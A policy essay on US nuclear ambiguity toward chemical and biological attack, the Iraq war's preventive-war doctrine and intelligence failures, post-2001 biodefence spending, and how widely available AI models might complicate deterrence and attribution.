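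### The case for staying ambiguous

Matthew Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, makes the fullest case for the existing policy. He argues that an ambiguous threat forces an attacker to bet both that the United States will not use nuclear weapons and that the attack will succeed against its conventional forces. If the United States firmly promises conventional retaliation, the attacker needs to win only the second bet. Even if a nuclear response is unlikely and the president would prefer another option, the possibility can still affect the decision of an attacker who risks a catastrophic loss.

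Ambiguity also lets a president sharpen the threat in a crisis, publicly or privately, or leave it in the background, as Costlow (2021) points out in *Believe It or Not*. He argues that a no-first-use pledge would remove this last chance to prevent a disaster. Besides chemical and biological attacks, his examples include Russian cruise missiles with conventional explosives, which could sink American nuclear submarines in port, and anti-satellite weapons, which could cut the links on which nuclear forces depend. With precise red lines, an enemy would also know how much it could get away with.

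Reassuring allies may be the strongest practical reason to keep threatening nuclear retaliation for non-nuclear attacks. Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and Germany all objected when the Obama administration considered a more restrictive policy. Several American allies live next to countries that might attack them with chemical weapons or massed artillery, and American reinforcements would take weeks to cross an ocean. Sagan fears that nuclear threats will encourage proliferation, but his opponents fear that withdrawing them would do so, because an ally that stopped trusting the American guarantee might want nuclear weapons of its own.

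Some analysts propose, as a compromise, that the United States reserve nuclear weapons for threats to its own existence or an ally's. Costlow replies that governments would not agree in time on what counts as such a threat. If North Korea were bombarding Seoul and millions were fleeing, for example, nobody could be sure whether it meant to destroy South Korea or stop short of that.

Costlow denies that there is a commitment trap, because a vague statement does not commit anyone to act. This is a good answer to Sagan's worry about reputation, but an opponent has less reason to believe a threat that a president can ignore without consequences.

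Costlow also studied the Soviet, Chinese and Indian no-first-use policies for nuclear weapons and a Soviet one for chemical weapons, and found that opponents had never fully believed any of them. He takes this as proof that such a pledge would bring the United States no benefit. But if opponents would not believe an American pledge either, they would still fear a nuclear response, and the pledge would weaken deterrence less than he supposes. Allies might still believe it, and their reaction is a better argument against the pledge than the reaction of opponents.

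### What surveys can test

Researchers in Prague tested one part of Sagan's trap on 1,001 American adults: whether voters punish a president who hints at nuclear weapons and then does not use them. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in which North Korea fires chemical weapons at Okinawa and kills 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. Before the attack, the president had posted a message in which he either just reported the danger, threatened an "overwhelming and devastating" response with all military options on the table, or named the nuclear arsenal. After the attack, he ordered either nuclear or conventional strikes, and participants rated how he had handled the crisis.

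When the president responded with conventional strikes, participants who had read the ambiguous threat approved of him about as much as those who had read no threat, while those who had read the explicit nuclear threat approved significantly less. After an ambiguous threat, participants also liked a nuclear response less than a conventional one, the opposite of what the trap requires. Neither threat increased support for using nuclear weapons. Participants probably understood the hint in the ambiguous threat, because in a follow-up with 151 people, respondents thought nuclear use almost as likely after that threat as after the explicit one.

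The experiment is evidence against the domestic half of Sagan's argument, at least for carefully vague threats, but it gives some support to his practical complaint about officials who cannot stay vague. A president whose general has announced that nuclear weapons "will be used" may be closer to having made an explicit threat than a vague one, although nobody has tested whether voters hold a president to a subordinate's words.

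Other research shows that public reluctance to use nuclear weapons depends heavily on how the choice is presented. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic et al., 2026), 2,957 Americans read in autumn 2024 about a then-hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States was going to win. They chose between fighting on and ending the war with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. When the article did not mention American deaths, 13.8% preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, compared with half when it predicted 40,000 American deaths. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8% to 35.9%.

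The researchers then showed people both bombs at once. Among those who had first seen only the larger one, support for some kind of nuclear strike rose from 27.6% to 40%, mostly because the smaller bomb looked better by comparison. One participant hated thinking this way but favored the smaller strike because it would spare American troops and kill fewer Iranians. This matters for the Pentagon's search for limited options, because a smaller weapon may replace a larger strike but may also attract people who would otherwise have chosen no nuclear strike. The study did not involve a chemical or biological attack, so its percentages don't directly measure support for a nuclear response to one. The results do suggest that the number of American dead would matter more to the public than the type of weapon that killed them.

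Surveys like these cannot show what a president would do. Participants spend a few minutes on a fictional article, with no advisers, disputed intelligence, allies to deal with or lives at stake. Presidents also care how foreign leaders react, and those in Tokyo or Pyongyang might draw conclusions from a broken threat that American voters would not. A president who wrongly believes that voters will punish backing down can feel compelled to carry out a threat. The evidence about actual leaders consists of a few conflicting cases. Kennedy felt bound by a vague warning, while Bush had privately decided not to act on his, though Iraq never tested that decision.

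### Small groups and unknown attackers

AI makes little difference to the logic of nuclear deterrence if the attacker is a government. A state that designs a pathogen with an AI model still has cities, armed forces and leaders who want to survive, so a nuclear threat is as likely to deter it as it was to deter Iraq.

The American promise protects non-nuclear states that keep their nuclear obligations, and a state could build an engineered pathogen without breaking any of those. On paper, the 2022 text rules out a nuclear reply to such a state even after a biological attack that killed millions. The reservations of 2010 and 2018 covered this case. Colby's praise for the 2018 policy suggests that the administration would want the reservation back, but officials who call the policy "unchanged" have not explained which version they mean.

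Nuclear threats are much less useful against the attackers AI might newly equip. A group of ten people in a rented laboratory has no territory to strike. A nuclear strike on the city where they worked would mostly kill people with no connection to the group, possibly in a friendly country or in the United States itself, and the group would know that a president was unlikely to order one. Some groups might welcome a strike. Sagan mentions Aum Shinrikyo when discussing enemies who are indifferent to nuclear destruction or look forward to it, and concludes that stopping them requires defence rather than deterrence.

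A nuclear-armed state can still threaten governments that help non-state groups. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review warns North Korea that the United States will hold it responsible for any transfer of nuclear weapons technology, material or expertise, including to a non-state group. A similar warning about pathogens would give a government a reason to guard its laboratories. But AI may reduce a group's need for a sponsor by supplying expertise that once had to come from a state programme. If a group used an AI model published by a country's companies, that country's government would not have chosen the target or known of the plot, so a nuclear threat against it would be hard to believe.

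Sagan lists several ways even a credible threat can fail, and three are especially relevant to chemical, biological and cyber attacks. An attacker may keep the attack too small to provoke a nuclear response. It may expect to remain unidentified, especially if it spreads a disease that doctors could mistake for a natural outbreak. Or it may try to make the attack look like someone else's work, so that the United States retaliates against the wrong country. Sagan had in mind states like Iran and Iraq, each of which might have gained from an American strike on the other. Cyber attackers already route their operations through other people's computers, and AI could let a small group that wants to start a war between larger powers carry out this last kind of attack.

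The third row of the table describes these cases. The threat does not deter an attacker who does not expect to be identified. It may still pressure the president to use nuclear weapons after mass deaths, when the public wants to know who did it before investigators have found out. With the invented numbers, the chance of nuclear use rises from 0.5% to 3%, and some of those strikes would hit a country that had nothing to do with the attack. Sagan's promise of conventional retaliation would not deter a hidden attacker either, but a mistaken conventional strike would do far less harm.

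## Preventive war and preemption after September 2001

A government that doubts it can deter an enemy may try to destroy the enemy's weapons before they can be used. Preemption means striking first against an attack that seems imminent, and preventive war means striking first against a danger that may arise later. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes them by motive. A state preempts to avoid being struck first, and it starts a preventive war to fight sooner rather than later, usually because it expects the enemy to grow stronger. The standard example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, after Egyptian forces had massed in Sinai. Israel's 1981 air raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 were preventive.

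International law generally accepts real preemption as self-defence but rejects most preventive attacks. According to RAND, the case for striking first depends on how certain the enemy's attack is and how much the state would gain by not waiting for it. Tanks massing at a border are good evidence of an attack, but a government considering preventive war has to predict what an enemy will be able to do, and will want to do, in several years. Political consequences can also outweigh a strong military case, as they did in October 1973, when Israel's leaders decided against preempting an Egyptian attack.

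### From the Tokyo subway to the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in Tokyo in March 1995, and the Oklahoma City bombing followed a month later. On 21 June President Bill Clinton signed a secret directive, the White House's *U.S. Policy on Counterterrorism* (1995). Clinton called it "unacceptable" for a terrorist group to acquire weapons of mass destruction and said there was "no higher priority" than preventing this or taking the weapons away. He reserved the option of acting alone to preempt attacks and told the Pentagon and the FBI to keep plans for seizing or destroying such weapons. But most of the directive concerns arrests, extradition and emergency response, because Clinton still treated terrorism largely as a crime.

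Clinton signed a second directive, *Protection Against Unconventional Threats to the Homeland and Americans Overseas*, in May 1998. He reasoned that American military superiority made enemies "increasingly likely to attack us in unconventional ways", for example with weapons of mass destruction in cities. If so, a stronger military would not remove the danger and might even increase it.

Specialists outside the government disagreed about how seriously to take this threat. Ashton Carter, John Deutch and Philip Zelikow, who all held senior government posts at some point, warned in 1998 that one catastrophic attack would divide American history into a before and an after. Sceptics replied that most terrorists wanted publicity and supporters, that mass killing could drive supporters away, and that even Aum Shinrikyo had fallen far short of its aims.

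That August, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, Clinton ordered a missile strike on the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. Officials said that a soil sample contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX and that the factory had links to Osama bin Laden. Many outside experts never accepted the evidence, and the factory did make medicines.

The attacks of September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people and left little doubt that some terrorists wanted mass casualties. Anthrax letters, first mailed a week later, killed five people and infected 17 others. *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (Ard 2023), a review of a book by the historian Melvyn Leffler, describes the pressure on President George W. Bush. Every day he received a long and alarming "threat matrix" of possible attacks, and the head of the FBI warned him of 300 potential terrorists in the country. Bush feared underestimating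 a threat again. Somebody close to him, quoted in The American Prospect's *Remembering Anthrax*, called the anthrax letters "the seminal event" of his administration.

The anthrax letters also raised suspicions about Iraq. In *Time*'s "Was There an Anthrax Push into War With Iraq?", David Willman recounts that ABC News wrongly reported in October 2001 that tests had found an additive typical of Iraqi anthrax. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told Willman that he had assumed Iraq was responsible. Tom Ridge, Bush's homeland security chief, recalled people at the White House who were "absolutely certain" of it. When Secretary of State Colin Powell made the case against Iraq at the United Nations in February 2003, he held up a vial of white powder and mentioned the letters. The FBI later traced the letters to an American army laboratory.

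Fear of another attack seems to explain when the United States went to war with Iraq, but older beliefs about Saddam Hussein explain much of why it chose Iraq. Stieb (2023), in *Confronting the Iraq War*, criticises Leffler for relying too much on Bush officials' later accounts of themselves, and points out that several of them had wanted to overthrow Hussein since the 1990s, when sanctions and inspections were losing support in Washington. In the week after the September attacks, Wolfowitz wrote that even a 10% chance of Iraqi involvement would justify giving "maximum priority" to eliminating the threat. Leffler and Stieb agree that the attacks came first and mattered.

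### The argument of 2002

Bush outlined his new policy at West Point in June 2002 and issued it that September as the National Security Strategy. Its chapter on unconventional weapons, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, contains the full argument.

The 2002 National Security Strategy argues that deterrence is less likely to work against terrorists and "rogue states" than it was against the Soviet Union. Terrorists want to kill civilians, some of them seek their own deaths, and they have no country to retaliate against. The rulers of rogue states such as Iraq and North Korea take more risks than Soviet leaders did and regard weapons of mass destruction as "weapons of choice". The technology is also spreading, and some of the governments that sponsor terrorists are trying to build these weapons and could pass them on. Because attackers can hide the weapons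 and use them without warning, waiting for clear signs of an attack could lead to a great many deaths. The strategy therefore concludes that the United States should strike first if necessary, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

Bush's officials called their policy preemption, but much of it was preventive war. Lawyers had traditionally looked for an imminent threat, such as an army visibly mobilising. The White House proposed to "adapt" that idea to enemies who do not mobilise. Steinberg, O'Hanlon and Rice (2002) objected in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* that this widened preemption to cover attacks on countries that showed no specific sign of attacking. The United States had used force preventively before, as in its 1983 invasion of Grenada, but had not made prevention so prominent in its declared policy.

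Steinberg and colleagues had few objections to striking known terrorist groups. Such groups rarely reveal when they will attack, but their record and statements show that they intend to. The three worried much more about applying the same rule to governments.

### Could Iraq be deterred?

There was good evidence that even brutal rulers respond to threats, because they value their power and their lives. As Steinberg and colleagues noted, North Korea may have had one or two nuclear weapons for a decade without attacking anyone. Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990, when it was unclear whether the United States would defend it, but he attacked no American ally in the region once the American commitment was clear. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, had herself written in 2000 that if such regimes acquired these weapons, using them would bring "national obliteration".

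Steinberg and colleagues saw a strong argument for keeping nuclear weapons from Hussein. He might have seized an oil field or attacked the Kurds, believing that the weapons would deter the Americans from overthrowing him. But that is a different danger from a surprise attack on an American city, and United Nations resolutions already required him to disarm.

The White House's greater fear was that Hussein would secretly give a weapon to terrorists. In *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a 2013 International Security summary of their research, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that a ruler would gain from such a handover only if he could stay anonymous, since one who did not mind retaliation could launch the attack himself. As evidence, they cite past terrorist attacks. Investigators traced 73% of high-casualty attacks worldwide to the group responsible,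 and 97% of attacks with moderate or high casualties on the territory of the United States or a major ally.

Finding the sponsor should then be fairly easy, they argue, because most terrorist groups have only one or two. A ruler would also entrust a nuclear weapon only to a group he had worked with for years, and investigators would connect that group with him. In 2013, Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

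This is a convincing case against a deliberate nuclear handover. It is weaker for biological weapons, because an outbreak may not look like an attack at first and many countries have the necessary materials. It also does not cover theft, because a threat of retaliation cannot deter a government from something it does not know is happening. Levi's *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* treats authorised transfers and security breaches as separate problems.

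### Weapons that did not exist

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them, and might hold up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* concluded that "these assessments were all wrong." The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, judged that Iraq had destroyed nearly all its banned weapons in 1991. The team recovered only a small number of old chemical munitions. Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended, but they were still in force when the Americans invaded.

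The agencies had made the opposite mistake before. After the 1991 war they discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than almost anyone had thought, even though Israel had destroyed its reactor only ten years earlier. Analysts resolved not to let Hussein fool them again. Their suspicion that he still had hidden weapons was reasonable, but the WMD Commission found that it gradually hardened into a presumption. They began to require proof that Iraq did not have the weapons and interpreted contrary evidence as a sign of Iraqi deception.

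Most intelligence agencies thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The tubes matched the size and material of those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story. The reports of mobile germ factories came almost entirely from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made them up. The president's daily briefings made matters worse because repeated reports on one subject seemed to confirm each other even when they came from the same source.

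The commission found no sign that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions. Stieb is more critical of the politicians, faulting them for setting up their own intelligence channels and making public claims stronger than the evidence. Bush spoke of a "massive stockpile" of biological weapons, although the CIA had warned that it had no specific evidence of the programme's size. Both accounts can be right, because politicians could have exaggerated the analysts' mistaken conclusions without having caused the mistakes.

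By early 2003, inspectors checking Iraq for weapons had found little and wanted more time, but Bush had decided that inspections could not succeed. Earlier inspections had helped persuade Hussein to get rid of his weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD*. His disarmament was hard to see partly because he had obstructed inspectors for years. A country that suspects a hidden arsenal can easily conclude that a ruler has one when he is actually hiding his weakness.

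### One per cent

In November 2001 the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the September attacks. According to a passage that the journalist Ron Suskind read aloud for PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...".

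Cheney was right that a small chance of an enormous disaster deserves attention. But treating 1% as 100% ignores the harm done by the response. Suppose that an attack would kill 100,000 people, and that a war would certainly prevent it but would kill 10,000. If the attack is certain, the war saves a net 90,000 lives. If the chance of attack is 1%, the expected loss from waiting is 1,000 lives, and the war would kill ten times that many. The expected deaths from waiting and from war are equal when the chance of attack is 10%. Questioning the scientists and watching their bank accounts, by contrast, does so little harm that a 1% chance easily justifies it.

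The error grows with the number of suspicions. If a government has a hundred suspicions of this kind, each with a 1% chance of being right, it should expect one real attack. Fighting a war over each suspicion would kill a million people to save 100,000.

The Bush administration did not respond to every threat with a 1% chance of being real as if it were certain, as the Washington Monthly observed in its review of Suskind's book. Doing so would have justified acting against dozens of countries, so a president needs some other basis for choosing among them. The original suspicion concerned scientists from Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons, but the United States made Pakistan an ally and invaded Iraq.

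Ard counts about 4,400 American and coalition military deaths and at least 110,000 Iraqi deaths in the war, and puts its cost at $2 trillion. The invasion also led insurgents to try to make chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group found that they had started a small programme with local supplies and expertise, although they had no chemical weapons scientists.

Defenders of the war compare these costs with what Hussein might have done later. Stephen Hadley, Rice's successor as national security adviser, said in the Washington Institute's *Weinberg Founders Conference Keynote Address* that the choice had been between "war now or a greater threat in the future". The absence of weapons in 2003 does not refute this, because sanctions might have collapsed and Hussein might have rearmed. But Hussein might also have died, or inspectors might have stayed, and the United States could still have gone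 to war later if it found that he was rearming.

The Heritage Foundation's *The New National Security Strategy* offered another defence in 2002, predicting that the doctrine could frighten other governments into giving up their weapons. Libya agreed to abandon its chemical and nuclear programmes in December 2003, though it had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since before the invasion of Iraq. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006. Steinberg and colleagues had warned that announcing such a doctrine would encourage enemies to hide what they most wanted to protect, and would give countries such as India and Russia an excuse for preventive attacks.

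Preventive strikes have sometimes worked without starting a war. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret with North Korean help, and Syria did not retaliate or rebuild it. Israel had photographs from inside the building, and the programme depended on that one site. In Iraq, the Americans had neither good evidence nor one key site they could destroy.

### Holding sponsors accountable

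Bush's officials had dismissed deterrence in 2002, but while American troops were still fighting in Iraq, they turned to it as a less drastic policy, threatening whoever helped terrorists obtain these weapons. The *National Strategy for Combating Terrorism* of September 2006 promised an "overwhelming response" against those who aided or sponsored an attack with them. It also called for publicizing the American ability to trace an attack, so that no sponsor would expect to stay hidden.

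After North Korea announced its nuclear test, Bush (2006) said in *Remarks on the Situation in North Korea* that he would hold it "fully accountable" for transferring nuclear weapons or material to states or "non-state entities", but he did not say how. Later that month, according to AP's *Bush warns N. Korea*, he again refused to specify the punishment, which kept this threat as ambiguous as older threats meant to deter chemical attack.

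In *Remarks by the National Security Advisor, Stephen Hadley*, Hadley (2008) extended the rule to any state, terrorist group or "other non-state actor" that supported or enabled terrorists' efforts to obtain these weapons. Such help included money, safe haven and "providing expertise". Hadley also thought that good defences could discourage terrorists, and that public argument about the morality of mass killing might reduce their support. In May 2008 he extended the rule to individuals too, The Washington Times (2008) reported.

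The rule is much less burdensome than preventive war because the United States has to act only if someone helps a terrorist. Its weakness is that Washington may not carry out the threat. American officials said in April 2008 that North Korea had helped Syria build its reactor. Much of that help came before Bush's warning, but the United States did not punish North Korea militarily, and in October it removed the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

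A country that promises to punish others also has to distinguish complicity from carelessness. If a government expects the same punishment for a theft as for a deliberate transfer, it has a good reason to guard its stocks, but it also has a reason to hide any loss when other countries most need to know about it.

### When the enabler is an AI model

A widely available AI model makes parts of the 2002 argument stronger. It can spread expertise faster than any rogue state could, and the people who use it to plan an attack may be as hard to deter as al-Qaeda was. But the conclusion that the United States should strike first depended on having a target. Osirak was a building, and Iraq was a country with a government to overthrow. A small group using a chatbot offers no comparable target for either a preventive or a nuclear strike. If anybody can download the model, copies will survive whatever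 happens to the company that made it. Large data centres are easier to find, and some strategists have proposed sabotaging those of a rival state, but that would not stop a group that already has a model.

Sponsor accountability is also hard to apply to AI-enabled attacks. Taken literally, Hadley's phrase "providing expertise" covers an AI company whose model an attacker used for guidance. But the company offers the same service to millions of people, rather than choosing whom to help as a sponsor does, and may never learn what one of them did with it. A government can make such a company more careful through regulation and lawsuits, at least in its own country.

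Lieber and Press's argument is also much weaker, because there is no longer a short list of suspects. They credit phone intercepts, informants and other routine police work for the high rate of attribution. Those methods would still help, but a group that gets its advice from software needs fewer members and no sponsor, so there are fewer people to overhear or recruit as informants.

False alarms are the biggest problem. To take invented numbers, suppose that intelligence agencies watch ten suspect states, two of which have secret weapons programmes, and that a company watches ten million people who ask its model about biology, ten of whom are planning an attack. Suppose also that the company's false-alarm rate is a hundredth of the agencies' rate.

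| | Suspect states | Users of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Number watched | 10 | 10 million |
| Real threats among them | 2 | 10 |
| Share of real threats detected | 90% | 90% |
| Share of innocent cases flagged by mistake | 10% | 0.1% |
| Correct alarms | 1.8 | 9 |
| False alarms | 0.8 | About 10,000 |
| Chance that an alarm is correct | 69% | About 0.09% |

An alarm about a state is correct more than two times in three, while an alarm about a user is correct only about once in 1,100 times, even though the test for users is much more accurate. Real threats are so rare among users that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. An alarm about a user may justify asking an employee to read the conversation, and the police can investigate further if the person has also bought suspicious materials, but the alarm would be far too unreliable to justify a raid or a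 missile strike.

Analysts would also be tempted to repeat the mistake they made over Iraq. When almost any group could have obtained expert help, finding no evidence of a weapons programme is less reassuring, and an innocent purchase of laboratory equipment is easier to mistake for part of one, as Iraq's aluminium tubes were. Preemption in its older sense is still reasonable when the police know that a particular group is preparing an attack. But a group that has never attacked anyone lacks the past record that Steinberg and colleagues accepted as a substitute for a visible threat.

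## Biodefence, resilience and finding the attacker

A government that has no target to strike and no sponsor to threaten can still try to make a biological attack fail, an approach called deterrence by denial. Prevention keeps pathogens, equipment and expertise away from people who might misuse them. Detection finds outbreaks early by testing patients, sewage or air. Vaccines and drugs protect people exposed to the agent. Armed forces learn to keep fighting during an outbreak, so that an enemy gains little by starting one. Attribution, establishing who carried out an attack well enough to act on it, serves punishment rather than denial, but American officials plan for it alongside the rest because much of the laboratory work is the same.

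The parts of biodefence depend on one another. Anthrax spores can take days or weeks to make someone ill, and antibiotics work far better before symptoms appear. The anthrax letters of 2001 gave eleven people the inhaled form of the disease, and five of them died. Health officials offered antibiotics to about 10,000 others who might have breathed in spores, and none of them fell ill. But officials knew whom to treat only because doctors had already recognised the first cases.

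### What it takes to deter an attacker

Suppose an attacker values success at 100, gives himself a 50 per cent chance of it and counts the effort of trying as a loss of 10. He puts the chance of punishment at 10 per cent and the loss from it at 200. An attack is worthwhile to him if his expected gain exceeds his expected loss, or *pB* > *C* + *qP*. He expects to gain 50 and lose 30, so he attacks.

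| | Expected gain (*pB*) | Expected loss (*C* + *qP*) | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| Biodefence halves his chance of success | 25 | 30 | No |
| Attribution raises the chance of punishment to 25% | 50 | 60 | No |
| He does not care about punishment | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| He does not care, and biodefence halves his chance of success | 25 | 10 | Yes |

Either better biodefence or better attribution alone would deter the first attacker. Attribution does not deter an attacker who is indifferent to punishment, and he would still find the attack worthwhile if defences halved his chance of success. To deter him, defences have to bring that chance below 10 per cent. Controls on materials make this easier because they raise the cost of trying. If they double it, a chance of success below 20 per cent is low enough.

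These invented numbers illustrate why specialists recommend different policies for different attackers. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, in an essay reprinted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), advise governments to concentrate on restricting the capabilities of terrorist groups, which may have apocalyptic aims. States have too much money and too many scientists for that to work well, so the three would rather influence what states want by making state laboratories more transparent, improving attribution and agreeing on penalties.

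Denial deters only if the attacker knows about the defences and believes they work, so a secret vaccine would save lives without discouraging anyone. Paxton (2024), in the collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, summarises a warning from the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that biodefence is generally weak, and that relying on it for deterrence while it is weak may encourage states and terrorists to seek biological weapons. She would put more emphasis on how much effort it takes to acquire the weapons and how little the owner gets in return. That is good advice as long as the weapons are hard to make, but it becomes less persuasive if AI makes them easier to make.

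Slow drug development is another weakness. The armed forces have historically needed more than five years to develop and field a vaccine or treatment. DVIDS's *Accelerating Medical Countermeasure Capabilities via Capability Portfolio Management (CPM) and Adaptive Acquisitions*, an article on the Pentagon's media service, says a drug begun today against a known threat may be irrelevant by the time it is ready. These long development times give an advantage to an attacker who can redesign an agent in months.

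### Spending after the anthrax letters

Before the attacks of 2001, the Defense Department accounted for more than half of federal spending on biological weapons prevention and defence. The anthrax letters turned biodefence into a large civilian programme. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group.

| Fiscal year | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
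|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 324 | 2,980 | 4,035 | 3,704 |
| Defense | 734 | 1,046 | 1,053 | 1,246 |
| Homeland Security and predecessors | 40 | 85 | 119 | 1,038 |
| Project BioShield | – | – | – | 885 |
| Postal Service | 175 | 587 | 0 | 0 |
| Other agencies | 54 | 272 | 397 | 333 |
| Total | 1,327 | 4,970 | 5,604 | 7,206 |

American biodefence spending more than quintupled in three years. The health department's share rose from about a quarter to half, while the Defense Department's fell from 55 to 17 per cent, although its budget grew too. This shift fits Frank Smith's argument that the American military left biodefence to civilians. The surge in spending fits the theory that governments change suddenly after a shock, since Clinton's directives in the 1990s described the same danger but produced no comparable increase.

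From 2001 to April 2008, the US government spent or allocated nearly $50 billion on preventing and defending against biological weapons, across eleven departments and agencies, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense, Fiscal Years 2001-2009* (2008). Less than 2% of that money went to prevention. President George W. Bush was asking for another $9 billion. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, a study of governments' growing reliance on drugs for security, puts the later total for civilian biodefence at about $79 billion. That figure overstates how much was spent only on defence against attack. In the 2014 budget, 88% of the civilian money was for programmes that also served other purposes, such as hospital preparedness and research on natural diseases.

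Project BioShield, which Congress approved in 2004, set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy medicines that had almost no commercial market. It added eleven products to the national emergency stockpile, including treatments for anthrax, botulism and smallpox. Their value is hard to judge because nobody has needed most of them. By about 2016 regulators had approved three anthrax antitoxins, which block the poison the bacteria release, at an estimated cost of several hundred million dollars. But *Questionable Efficacy of Therapeutic Antibodies in the Treatment of Anthrax* points out that patients in the 2001 anthrax attacks had the best survival rate on record for inhaled anthrax with only antibiotics and supportive care.

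Detection has been less successful. In 2003 the government began installing BioWatch, a network of air samplers in more than thirty cities. Technicians collect the filters by hand and test them in a laboratory, so results take up to a day and a half. Government auditors counted 149 alarms by 2014, none from an attack. Some of the samplers had picked up harmless relatives of the target bacteria. *Anthrax revisited* still lists BioWatch among the main American preparations for another anthrax attack, alongside disease surveillance, laboratories and drug stocks.

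New agencies, stockpiles and a large permanent budget are the strongest kind of evidence that doctrine has changed. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and relied mainly on nuclear weapons to deter biological attacks. After 2001 it also prepared seriously to survive one at home.

### The military's turn

The armed forces caught up after another shock, COVID-19. In November 2021 Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to prepare for natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. The Department of Defense published the *2023 Biodefense Posture Review*, the first of its kind, in August 2023. It describes an "unprecedented number of complex biological threats", made more varied by advances in biotechnology, and sets out reforms to prepare the department for them through 2035.

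Deborah Rosenblum, a senior official, said at the time that biodefence was no longer a matter for specialised units and that "the whole joint force must be capable of fighting through biothreats", in an interview reported on Joint Base San Antonio's website. Preparing forces to do this is a narrower form of denial than vaccinating a population. An enemy that releases a pathogen at an American port probably wants to delay the ships there, so the attack fails if they sail on time, even if some of the crew fall ill.

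The Pentagon also changed its approach to medicines. It had developed each one against a particular agent on a fixed list, usually an agent that an enemy had already turned into a weapon. Officials concluded that this "one bug, one drug" method could not work against a nearly limitless number of possible threats, Joint Base San Antonio reported. They now wanted treatments that would work against many agents. Such drugs have proved hard to make. Antibiotics already work fairly well against most bacteria, so the harder task is to develop broad treatments for viruses.

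The review changed declared policy and created a Biodefense Council of senior officials to coordinate the work. It did not lead to a surge in spending comparable to the one after 2001.

### New documents, old ideas

*A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence*, published in March 2026 by the Pentagon's National Defense University, found that the United States has no complete strategy for deterring biological attack and relies too heavily on denial. Diane DiEuliis and James Giordano of the university give the reasons in a companion article. States can hide biological weapons programmes inside legitimate research, the effects of an attack may be slow or ambiguous, and the culprit is often hard to identify. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026) concludes that denial is "by itself insufficient".

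The framework groups its proposals under three headings. The armed forces should prepare for an attack and limit its effects, with more training and a better system for tracking disease. The government should reduce the threat by keeping pathogens, expertise and sensitive data out of enemies' hands, partly through Cooperative Threat Reduction, a programme that began by securing Soviet weapons. It should also identify attackers and hold them accountable, with help from AI. In *DTRA, NDU Host High-Stakes Rollout of New Biological Weapons Deterrence Framework*, Tune (2026) reports that the officials who discussed the framework at its launch spent much of their time on what they called "denial defense", a joint effort by several departments to convince enemies that a biological attack would bring no strategic advantage.

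The threat of punishment came from Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official responsible for both nuclear deterrence policy and biological defence. In his speech at the launch on 12 March, Kadlec mentioned a wide range of possible responses and said that "those who employ biological weapons will regret their choice" (Tune, 2026, *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*). This is calculated ambiguity again, since his words could refer to anything from sanctions to a nuclear strike.

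So far the framework and the speech have changed only what officials say. That could change, because the Pentagon was planning to update the 2023 review. In October, Army officials were still waiting for what they called an "imminent biodeterrent posture" from the defence secretary's office.

The Army's new biodefence strategy, which appeared by early September, mentions AI prominently. Dan Driscoll, then Army secretary, wrote in the foreword that biotechnology and AI are "dramatically lowering the barrier to engineering biological weapons", and that adversaries see these weapons as a way to disrupt supply and mobilisation. The Army aims to be able to "deploy, fight, and win decisively in a bio-contested environment" by 2035.

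Driscoll's claim about AI is stronger than the evidence from uplift studies, which have found large gains on written questions but not yet in laboratory work. The Army's plans would still be useful if he is wrong, because soldiers also catch naturally occurring diseases.

Portable genetic sequencers are the most concrete change. Defense One's *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* describes kits the size of a computer printer that work with a laptop and don't need internet. They can classify a sample as a known or new threat in about a day, while sending it to the United States could take weeks. An Army microbiologist said her junior soldiers can run the tests unsupervised, using protocols she wrote. The Army also wants to use AI to combine medical, environmental and intelligence data and spot outbreaks sooner, with a person checking the results.

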